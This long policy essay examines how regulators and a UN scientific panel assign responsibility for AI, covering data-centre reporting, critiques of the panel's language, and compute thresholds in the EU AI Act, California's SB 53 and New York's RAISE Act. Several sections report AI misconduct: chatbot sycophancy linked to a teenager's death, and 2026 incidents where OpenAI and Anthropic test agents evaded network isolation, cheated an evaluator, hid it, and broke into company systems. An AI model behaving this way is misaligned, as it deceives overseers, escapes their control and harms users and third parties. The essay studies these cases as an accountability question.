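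The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive makes reporting mandatory for data centres whose computers need at least 500 kilowatts. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, operators report each site's energy use, water use, reuse of waste heat and renewable supply to a European database every year. The 1,024-chip cluster would have to report, but a 256-chip cluster, which needs about 330 kilowatts, would not.

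The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites but exempts trade secrets, and the 2024 rules keep the data for individual sites confidential. The Commission publishes only totals and averages from the database, for each country and for the EU. These figures help with the host rule but do little for the other three, because they don't identify owners or tenants. The indicators also don't separate AI from other computing.

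Companies have a reasonable case for keeping their sites' electricity use secret. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's power figures into an estimate of its chips. A rival could do the same with a site's electricity use, and perhaps learn of a large training run months before the model's release. Security is another reason, since the IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones.

The case for secrecy is weaker for facts that are already public. Xie and colleagues located nearly 10,000 data centres from public sources, and the IEA uses satellites to track the construction of AI sites. The main remaining secrets are each site's monthly electricity use and who rents the site. An annual figure published a year late would reveal little about a current training run but would still let outsiders calculate a site's emissions.

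Grid operators can't wait a year, because they have to decide now which power lines to build. Companies often request larger connections than their data centres need at first and add servers gradually, so grid operators don't know the real load in advance. Companies could solve much of that problem by giving grid operators confidential forecasts, which competitors wouldn't see. Households that pay for the new lines would still need published figures to judge whether the data centres were paying their share.

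## The UN scientific panel's report and who it holds responsible

The United Nations panel's *Preliminary Report* supplies several of the totals discussed above, including the billion weekly users and the 95% test score. Governments with few AI experts of their own may rely on it more than on any other survey, so its account of who is responsible for AI matters as well as its numbers. Critics accuse the panel of describing AI as if nobody made it. Their criticism is strong when applied to the report's definition of AI and its accounts of harm, but much weaker when applied to its pages on market power.

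### A mandate to inform

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members come from all the UN's regional groups and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March and published their report on 1 July. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

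The General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it excluded military AI. The panel is sometimes prescriptive anyway, as when it writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. The mandate limits only what the panel may recommend, so the panel can still state which company did what. The report's disclaimer allows for this by noting that information about specific companies implies no endorsement.

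Governments can't edit the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A week after the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had still not settled how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

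The members do have to agree among themselves. The report reflects their broad consensus, though nobody has to endorse every point.

### Companies in one place, victims in another

The United Nations panel identifies three steps in the AI supply chain where a single company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for chip production and Nvidia for chip design. In cloud services and in paid access to AI models, the three largest suppliers reportedly hold over 60% of each market.

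The breakdown by country covers political influence as well as hardware. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

On languages, the report gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" in Tigrinya, and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics to one about intravenous insecticides.

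The panel also breaks down some harms by victim. About 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, and an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their pictures turned into sexualized images.

A reader can therefore learn which companies dominate a market and which people suffer harm, but rarely which company's product harmed them. The panel doesn't name the translation service behind the Tigrinya errors, or the apps that people used to make the images of children. Of the eight headings in the chapter on evidence, also, only one has people or organizations as its subject: "Only a handful of actors have trained frontier artificial intelligence models". In others, the subject is AI, which "can erode the shared reality" or "is transforming human rights".

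### How people dropped out of the definition

The most detailed criticism of this language comes from Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls the panel's picture of AI "the system from nowhere", meaning a product presented as if it had no maker. He traces the problem through four official definitions of AI:

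| Definition | Where the objectives come from | How it treats autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | "Designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | "Varying degrees of autonomy" |

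The panel adds that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that the word "experience" hides how companies obtained the data, which writers and artists are contesting in court. He also thinks definitions shape policy, because an official who starts from the panel's wording will ask what AI does, when the useful question is what companies have designed it to do.

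In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, Bryson (2024) made a similar complaint to an earlier UN body, saying that its interim report presented AI as "unknowable and almost ungovernable" and that one of the report's headings mishandled AI's agency.

Dropping "human-defined" doesn't necessarily free companies of responsibility, however. If a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a company whose chatbot had learned to flatter people could argue that the law didn't apply because nobody had set that objective. The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" rules out that argument. The EU's AI Act also doesn't need to mention people in its definition of AI, because it separately defines providers and deployers and gives each of them duties. The panel's report has no such definitions, so Salvaggio's point is stronger against the report than against the Act.

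Salvaggio's best example is a sentence about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The panel writes that because humans prefer agreement, "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. This wording attributes sycophancy to users' preferences and to the chatbots themselves, without mentioning any company. In his account, companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that makes a model's highly rated answers more likely. This strengthened the flattery, and executives released the product anyway.

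### Which companies the panel names

The report does name companies, mostly in connection with money, market share and technical achievement:

| Companies | What the panel names them for |
|---|---|
| ASML, TSMC, Nvidia | Dominating one step each in making AI chips |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Capital spending, which should reach $770 billion in 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Z.ai | Annualized revenue, over $70 billion in total |
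| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta | Numbers of users |
| Anthropic | Mythos, a model that finds serious software flaws |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and others | Models that anyone can download |

None of these entries describes harm a company has already caused. The closest is the entry on Mythos, which the panel believes would threaten critical infrastructure if the wrong people obtained it.

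The panel's box on deaths linked to sycophancy describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long, sexually explicit conversations with a chatbot, and it quotes the chatbot's last messages to him. The panel calls the problem "an industry-wide challenge" and doesn't name the company. To identify it, a reader has to follow the reference to the US Senate testimony of the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, who had sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI. In a box about elections, the panel names Romania's Constitutional Court, which annulled a presidential election, but not the social media platform in the dispute.

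The panel also leaves out names when the news is good, so it would be wrong to conclude that it was simply protecting companies. It reports that an AI assistant in a "national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign rival. The article it cites is about SberHealth, a Russian company.

In at least one place, the panel makes a figure misleading by leaving out the company's name. It writes that "AI developers" reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, and the figure is for Google alone.

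### Where the panel does blame decisions in companies

Salvaggio quotes the report's statement on page 38 that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". He thinks most of the report undermines this statement, but more of the report supports it than he suggests.

The panel concludes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities "sit inside private firms", because private companies build most of the leading models. It notes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for holding a model back. Governments mostly see the results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

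The panel is just as direct about persuasion, which it calls "engineered, not inevitable". It cites research in which post-training, where a developer adjusts a finished model's behaviour, made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions given to the model added as much as another 27%. The sentence about chatbots developing sycophancy is on the same page, and this inconsistency suggests hasty drafting by 40 people as much as a shared ideology.

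Salvaggio is also only partly right about copyright. He writes that the panel treats it purely as an obstacle to building AI capacity. That is true of one passage, about "legal clarity on copyrighted training data", but elsewhere the panel asks how copyright law should adapt to AI. His point about the workers who label data and rate answers is better supported. The panel lists data annotation among the subjects that need more research and says almost nothing about the working conditions of the people who do it.

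So his claim that the people responsible are "effectively absent" is too strong for the report as a whole. It is a fair description of the definition and the case studies, which are probably the parts officials will remember and copy.

### Warning about concentration while promoting adoption

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, credits the panel with discussing corporate power more directly than earlier UN documents did. But he objects that the panel warns that a handful of firms control AI, then encourages poorer countries to adopt it with the help of private investment. He argues that much of that money will end up with the same firms.

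McNeil describes a country whose own companies build data centres at home. If those companies fill the centres with Nvidia chips, use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software and run OpenAI's models, the country has more AI but hardly more control over it. He has the same worry about the UN's proposed Global Fund on AI if technology companies contribute the computing power and training. He thinks spreading AI and reducing concentration are separate goals, and that the UN treats them as one.

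Parts of the report support him. The panel suggests giving local developers computing credits and preferential access to companies' models, both of which would tie those developers to a supplier. The report also lists "opening new markets for suppliers" among the advantages of wider access to computing.

McNeil exaggerates when he writes that the panel advocates "rapid" diffusion. The panel warns in its summary against "rapid, unchecked deployment" and says several times that access alone brings little benefit. It also points to open-weight models, which partly reduce the dependence he describes. A country that used them would still need chips, probably Nvidia's, so his argument is stronger for hardware than for models.

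### The demand to name ownership

The Manushya Foundation, a Southeast Asian human-rights group, wants the panel to make "ownership and the business model of Big Tech corporations" its central finding. It argues that the panel's evidence already supports this.

The foundation's most interesting objection is to comparing countries at all. If the panel reports that the United States has three quarters of AI supercomputing, Americans in general seem to benefit, when most of the gains go to the shareholders of a few companies. The foundation argues that a call-centre worker in Manila and a customer-service agent in London who has lost her job to AI have more in common with each other than either has with the owners of the company behind the model. Malm and Hornborg made much the same point about climate change.

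The foundation overstates its case when it says the panel is frightened of the word "ownership." The panel writes that more inclusive AI requires addressing imbalances in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" it. In a list of subjects for further study, the panel also asks who owns the chain of technology behind AI and who captures the surplus, though it does not answer these questions.

The panel could not have answered them with the evidence it presents, which includes figures for companies' spending and revenue but none for who holds their shares or how the profits are divided. That evidence would support a central finding that a few companies dominate AI. The foundation goes further and claims that chatbots will keep exploiting lonely people until someone removes the profit motive. To test that claim, the panel would need to compare commercial chatbots with similar ones from public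 or non-profit developers, and it cites no such comparison.

### Consensus, lawsuits and unintended behaviour

The panel has some reasonable excuses for its caution. Its forty members come from countries with competing interests in AI, including the United States, China and Russia, and they had about three months for the report. They could agree that sycophancy is dangerous much faster than they could agree on which company handled it worst. Several of the cases are also in court, and scientists may not want to name a defendant before a judge has ruled.

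These are only partial excuses. The panel could have named Character.AI as the company in Garcia's lawsuit without taking a position on whether she was right. That would have been a statement of fact, which a scientific mandate clearly allows.

A stronger defence of the panel's language is that developers don't intend everything their models do. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes this to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. OpenAI had not intended the model to flatter users, so "developed" isn't an absurd word for what happened. But the company chose the feedback, released the update and was able to withdraw it. Salvaggio writes that the panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, but this case was plausibly both.

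The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up a more dramatic example in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. The brief summarizes what happened between May and July, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

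Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion that the agents pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned". The panel also found failures in network isolation, monitoring, response, and the handling of passwords and other credentials. OpenAI was at least partly responsible for these areas, since it ran the tests.

The brief drew the same kind of criticism as the July report. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces the rules weakly. They also object to sentences that put the blame on the agents, such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to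 fail", which describes a software failure.

The panel had partly answered this objection in advance. It explains in the brief that "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Salvaggio had asked for almost exactly this in July. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel then does not follow its own warning, for example when it writes that agents "willingly" took a risk to benefit their group.

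They would rather rely on legal liability, which doesn't require anyone to determine what happens inside a model. The panel discusses liability but sees difficulties in proving causation, in deciding what reasonable care means for advanced AI, and in covering losses too large for one firm to pay.

Whether OpenAI intended the break-in matters less for responsibility than either side implies. The company designed the training, ran the tests and decided what the agents could reach, so it was well placed to prevent the damage either way. Intention matters more for choosing a remedy. A regulator can order a company to remove a harmful feature it added deliberately. But if the behaviour arose in training and nobody knows how to remove it reliably, the company may be unable to comply, and the regulator would do better to demand stronger isolation or to stop the training.

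### What governments cut from a climate report in 2014

Salvaggio recommends the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model because it repeatedly reminds readers that human activity causes global warming. But "human activity" doesn't identify who is responsible either, and in 2014 governments stopped the IPCC's authors from being more specific.

That April, government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a major IPCC report on reducing emissions, which they do line by line. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income, using the World Bank's categories. They showed that upper-middle-income countries, such as China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions, while rich countries still emitted far more per person.

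Several developing and emerging economies, prominently Saudi Arabia, objected to the figures that grouped countries by income. The 1992 UN climate convention uses its own lists of countries and places the heaviest duties on those that were already industrialized. Grouping countries by income could have suggested that China or Brazil should do more, a year before negotiators were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris. Saudi Arabia is a developing country under the convention but a high-income one in the World Bank's categories. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, but the figures remained in the full report.

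In *Science* that July, some of the report's authors drew different lessons from the dispute. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), regretted the loss and called for better research on how to group countries. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), had more sympathy for the objectors, since any way of sorting countries can affect what negotiators expect of them. Edenhofer and Minx, in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014), defended the approval process, comparing scientists to mapmakers and governments to the navigators who choose the route.

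In Berlin, governments deleted the climate scientists' breakdown, but the figures were still available in the full report. No government had the power to delete anything from the AI panel's report, so the panel itself decided to leave companies out of its accounts of harm. It has not published a longer version that names the companies, only a list of 386 references where a reader willing to search can find some of them.

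However, the AI panel's freedom makes its report easier for governments to dismiss than a climate summary they have approved line by line. No government has to accept any of the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the United Nations.

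## Laws and ratings that single out developers

A scientific panel can describe a harm without naming the company behind it, but a regulator has to know which companies its rules cover. Legislators usually identify these companies by a test that only a few meet, rather than by name. For advanced AI, the usual test is the amount of compute used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the compute threshold in most American bills to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold survived in state law.

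### How the EU turns operations into duties

The EU's AI Act sorts models into two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", a danger that could spread widely through the EU.

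A large developer reaches the upper tier quickly. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so the H100's 8-bit speed is good enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 H100e and achieves 40% of their peak speed:

10²⁵ / (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 126,000 seconds

That is about a day and a half. The 10²⁶ FLOP in the American laws would take about two weeks.

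The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before training has finished. The company must report the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain its method. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a company that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

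Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The provider gives most of this information to the Commission's AI Office or to companies that build on the model, but the training-data summary is public.

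A provider can contest the systemic-risk label, but it has to make the case itself. Safeguards don't count, so a model that could help somebody build a weapon keeps the label even if the developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, kept these dates. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products,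 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office sent particular companies its first formal questions under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, and another covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the safety questions, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

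### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 adds a revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer with gross revenue of more than $500 million a year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days (McGuireWoods, 2025). They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company.

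New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. According to BillTrack50, large developers will file disclosure statements with the office, fund it, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

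| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August | In force since January | Starts January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
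| Main recipient of filings | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Main public documents | Training-data summary | Risk framework, release reports, anonymized incident report | Risk framework |

The European reporting deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice that describes the Act's duties in detail. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health or property, with ten days for a death.

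Illinois has also passed a law, which goes further than California's and New York's by requiring developers to hire outside evaluators. California's legislature added that requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped the requirement from its bill, after strong opposition.

CSIS found only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that the California and New York laws would in practice cover just those two developers, which is almost certainly too few. On the assumptions above, Anthropic could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks with a tenth of the chips it was using at the end of 2025. Outsiders have estimated compute only for models on which they found enough evidence. The companies know their own figures, and the Commission treats those it receives as confidential.

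### An incident the law didn't cover

SB 53 was less than a year old when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the OpenAI break-in fell outside the law. California defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and also sets a high bar for reportable incidents. In September, the governor responded with an order asking state agencies how to extend reporting to cases where developers lose control of a model (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

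The European definition is wider. It covers a single death, violations of fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. A developer might therefore have to report a break-in like OpenAI's to the EU, though it could argue that the Act does not cover a test model it had never released there.

California may soon tighten its rules. In September Governor Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations that include security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These are proposals for the legislature,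 so SB 53 still sets developers' duties for now.

### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried to stop state laws of this kind. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order also set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

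An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026. The order's main effect so far may be on legislators in other states, who have to consider whether a new law would be challenged in court.

By mid-2026 five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreed to let the US government's AI testing centre examine their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the wider testing scheme that the president ordered in June. The same month, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. That step was more drastic than anything SB 53 allows against a single company, and it involved no compute threshold.

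### When a second company retrains the model

Companies often take another company's model and train it further. The Commission counts the second company as a provider only if it changes the model significantly, so that a hospital adapting a chatbot to its own records doesn't face the same paperwork as OpenAI. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

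Take an original trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is

⅓ × 3 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁵

A company that uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model stays below the limit, but one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original is above the systemic-risk threshold, the modified version also counts as a systemic-risk model, so the second company must notify the Commission and carry out its own evaluations and risk assessment.

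The result can change if the second company doesn't know how much compute the original took and has no way to estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the limit then falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 0.33 × 10²⁵:

| Compute used to modify the model | Original's compute known | Original's compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | Provider |

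A developer that keeps its training compute secret can thus shift legal duties to its customers. A customer planning a large modification has good reason to ask for that figure before signing a contract.

The Commission uses a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one. This treats small and large models alike, but it exempts some very large modifications. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a company could add 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, even though that is nine times the systemic-risk threshold for a new model.

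Another weakness is that the one-third threshold can miss successive modifications. If three companies in a row each add 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the first model, together they add 80% of the original compute. Yet each company adds less than a third, even counting earlier additions as part of the original.

The more serious problem is probably small modifications. Somebody who retrains an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards may need very little compute, so the change most likely to cause harm is unlikely to reach the limit. The Commission says few modifications reach it today. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

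### Provider, deployer and the space between them

The AI Act also divides duties between the companies that make a system and those that use it. If the software that the supermarket buys to sort job applications runs on a third company's general-purpose model, the model's developer owes the duties described above. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company will have to manage risks, check its data, document the system, make human oversight possible and monitor the system's performance after sale. The supermarket will then have duties as a deployer.

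When an applicant is rejected in December 2026, the high-risk part of this scheme does not yet apply. Laws on discrimination and data protection still do, but the software company's main duties under the Act don't begin for another year. The duties that already apply to deployers mostly concern disclosure. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* lists labelling deepfakes, disclosing some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and informing people about systems that read their emotions or sort them by biometric traits.

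Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which oversees the model, and a national authority, which oversees the software unless the same company made both. If the software treats older applicants unfairly, the cause may be the model, the software company's instructions to it, or the way the supermarket uses the scores. Each regulator could reasonably suspect the part that the other oversees. The Act does let the software company complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and the AI Office has opened a channel for this.

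Another gap arises when a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model on the European market, but a software company sells a product containing the model there anyway. The Commission then considers the software company to be the model's provider. That is fair to the developer, but the new provider may know very little about how the model was trained and would struggle to document it.

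The laws in California and New York avoid most of these questions by placing duties only on developers. SB 53 places no duties on a bank that lets a chatbot make bad lending decisions, or on the cloud company that rents out the chips. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required the operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, and developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In an order of September 2026, he asked how the state could require a "kill switch", but that would again be a duty for developers.

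### Grades for companies

Some countries rely more on publicity than on penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues contrast South Korea, which has a comprehensive AI statute, with Japan, whose 2025 AI Promotion Act lets the government request information and publish what it finds but doesn't penalize private companies. Independent groups that grade developers also use publicity.

The best known of these ratings is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Its 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as those that could aid biological or cyber terrorism. Another project grades companies on the promises that 20 of them made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

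These grades let a buyer or journalist compare developers, which an industry average can't do, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and says little about it may get a worse grade than one that describes modest tests at length. A fairly good grade also doesn't guarantee good results. Anthropic led the Seoul ranking, but its agents were among those that broke out of their test environments in 2026.

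It is hard to tell whether the ratings have changed what companies do. CSIS cites 2025 Oxford research showing that developers' own safety frameworks already matched much of the EU's Code of Practice. Ratings may have contributed, but so could the Seoul promises, the prospect of legislation, and the advice the same companies gave to the people writing the rules. Industry opposition helped weaken the rules in both New York and Europe on outside evaluation, which would let others check the claims behind the grades. That suggests bad grades alone put limited pressure on companies.

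### Who checks what developers disclose

A legal duty to disclose has the same weakness if nobody checks what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify them. The first half is well developed, but for the second, SB 53 only requires large developers to say whether they used outside evaluators. The report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

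The European Commission has more formal power. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw the model. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The copyright questions alone went to almost as many companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

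Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it is building secure environments to test models itself. Until it can do that routinely, much of its knowledge about them will come from the companies. The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe, or if the company can't find a suitable expert. The second exception is awkward because the company itself is responsible for the search.

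Employees can fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects workers who report dangers, and the AI Office has a secure tool for whistleblowers. New York's legislature dropped such protection from the RAISE Act.

### Whether training compute still picks out the right companies

The EU set its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with the models of 2023 in mind. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of compute also produces a better model each year. The threshold once singled out a handful of companies, but it could end up covering many that are well behind the frontier.

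Both thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses at inference, after training. A model can score much higher when it has more time to reason, so two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defends using it because a developer knows the figure before training ends, while test scores are available only once there is a model to test. That is a good reason to use compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but not to treat it as a final verdict, and the Act doesn't quite treat it as one. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, even if the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same. A company that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in late 2026 could plausibly show that the model is nowhere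 near the best.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who has no such interest, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities in February, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

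Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would align Europe with the American states and save the AI Office's small staff some work. It would also no longer cover the roughly fifteen models that Epoch AI placed between the two thresholds in May 2026. Some of those are probably harmless by current standards, but the Commission would need to review the others one by one.

### Cheap models and rich start-ups

A threshold can also miss a dangerous model because it was cheap to train. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that focusing on the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more.

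A developer can get a cheap and capable model by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The EU's rules do not count the large model's training toward the small model's total. Suppose a company distils a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a smaller one, using 0.3 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data and 0.4 × 10²⁵ for the training itself. The small model's total is 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption does not apply to it, even if it has kept most of the large model's dangerous knowledge.

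New York's legislators considered covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million but deleted the clause. They may have been right, because a rule that covers one technique could lead developers to make small models powerful in other ways. A Michigan bill would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million in total on models in the past year. Developers would find that rule harder to avoid by splitting the work into cheap steps.

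Europe addresses the same problem through designation, which lets the Commission place a small model in the upper tier once it has evidence that the model is as capable as the large ones. California's legislature considered and abandoned a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and then waited for a new law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but designation would be faster. Designation still works only after somebody has noticed the model, which may be too late for open weights because people who have downloaded them can keep using them.

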